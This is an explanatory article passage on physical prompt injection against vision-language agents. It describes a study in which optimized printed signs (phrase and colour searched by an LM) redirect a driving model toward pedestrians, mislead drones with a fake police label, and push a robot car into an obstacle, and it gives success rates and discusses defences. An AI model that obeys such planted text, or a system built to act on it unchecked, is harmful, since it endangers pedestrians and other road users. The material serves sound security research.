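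All this assumes that the language model only requests phases and that a conventional controller enforces the timing. HeraldLight's model may choose any green time above zero and up to 40 seconds. If a city let such a model switch the lights directly, false input or a model error could give drivers a one-second green, and the rule about conflicting greens wouldn't prevent it. Something outside the model has to enforce the timing limits, just as a bank can cap what an email assistant spends.

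### Signs that redirect a vehicle

A list of forbidden combinations can't cover a vehicle's choices the way it covers a traffic signal's. "Drive forward" is correct on an empty road but could be fatal at a crossing with people on it. A signal monitor can compare two voltages without any information about traffic, but a device that vetoed dangerous driving would have to detect pedestrians using cameras or other sensors, which an attacker might also fool.

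Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether printed signs could redirect vehicles controlled by a vision-language model. Their attacker can't touch the vehicle or its software but knows the model's prompt and can try signs on the model beforehand.

The attacker designs a sign in two stages. First, a language model proposes short phrases, gets feedback on which ones worked, and builds a list of candidates. A search program then tests combinations of phrase and colours on a set of images, favouring those that most often produce the decision the attacker wants. The wording matters most, but colour can decide the outcome. In one street scene, a sign with the word "Proceed" failed, but the same word in slightly different colours made the driving model continue towards pedestrians.

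The driving test used DriveLM, an agent that answers a series of questions about images from six cameras and then chooses an action. Burbano and colleagues added the signs digitally to real road photographs. They also tested two drone agents on simulated images. One chooses a roof for an emergency landing, and the other looks for a particular police car. To mislead the second agent, the attacker put "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" on a civilian car. Like the fake vehicles in the signal attacks, that label is false information rather than an instruction.

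UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes a physical test with printed signs placed in front of a small robot car in the corridors of a university building. A second robot blocked the way, so the right command was to stop.

The table shows how often each model made the attacker's chosen decision. The driving and drone tests included only images that the search program hadn't used to design the signs.

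| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, road photographs | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |
| Drone, finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Drone, choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |

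InternVL2.5, a small open model, looks more resistant than GPT-4o. In the driving test, the sign raised its rate of dangerous choices by about 18 percentage points, compared with about 80 for GPT-4o. But InternVL2.5 often made the dangerous choice even without a sign. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to redirect on new images because it reads text better. If they are right, improving a model's reading could make this attack easier unless developers also train the model to resist it.

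In one robot test, GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but it still gave the command to do so because the sign suggested that it was safe. Signs in Spanish, Chinese and a mix of English and Spanish ("Turn izquierda") also worked on DriveLM, so people nearby might not understand what a sign was for.

### From test agents to driverless cars

These rates don't predict how often a sign would redirect a driverless taxi. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 are general models from 2024 with no special training for driving, and newer models may respond differently. The tests treated the model's written answer as the driving command. Each road photograph showed a single moment, whereas a real car gets many views of a sign as it approaches. The robot results also came from photographs, taken with the robot's camera under varied lighting, so they count wrong commands rather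 than crashes.

Some deployed cars have sources of information that the tested agents lacked, such as the lidar and radar on Waymo's driverless taxis, which measure distances and can't read signs. How far a sign could influence such a car depends on whether a language model affects its steering or braking, which the tests don't show. Burbano and colleagues argue that special training for driving doesn't by itself remove this kind of weakness, though they didn't test a specially trained model.

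The car needs to follow some written instructions, which rules out the simplest defence of ignoring them all. A road worker may hold up a sign to direct traffic around a hazard, and Burbano and colleagues mention online videos of autonomous vehicles struggling with such workers. Obeying only authenticated signs would work on a closed site with known staff, but on a public street the car can't know in advance who will have a good reason to direct it. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task, which is the judgement that failed in their tests.

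A car could still have a partial version of the conflict monitor, in the form of a separate braking system with its own distance sensor that could stop the car for an obstacle whatever the language model outputs. This would probably have kept the robot car from driving into the robot in front of it. It wouldn't stop a car from following a false sign down the wrong road, because nothing would be in the way.
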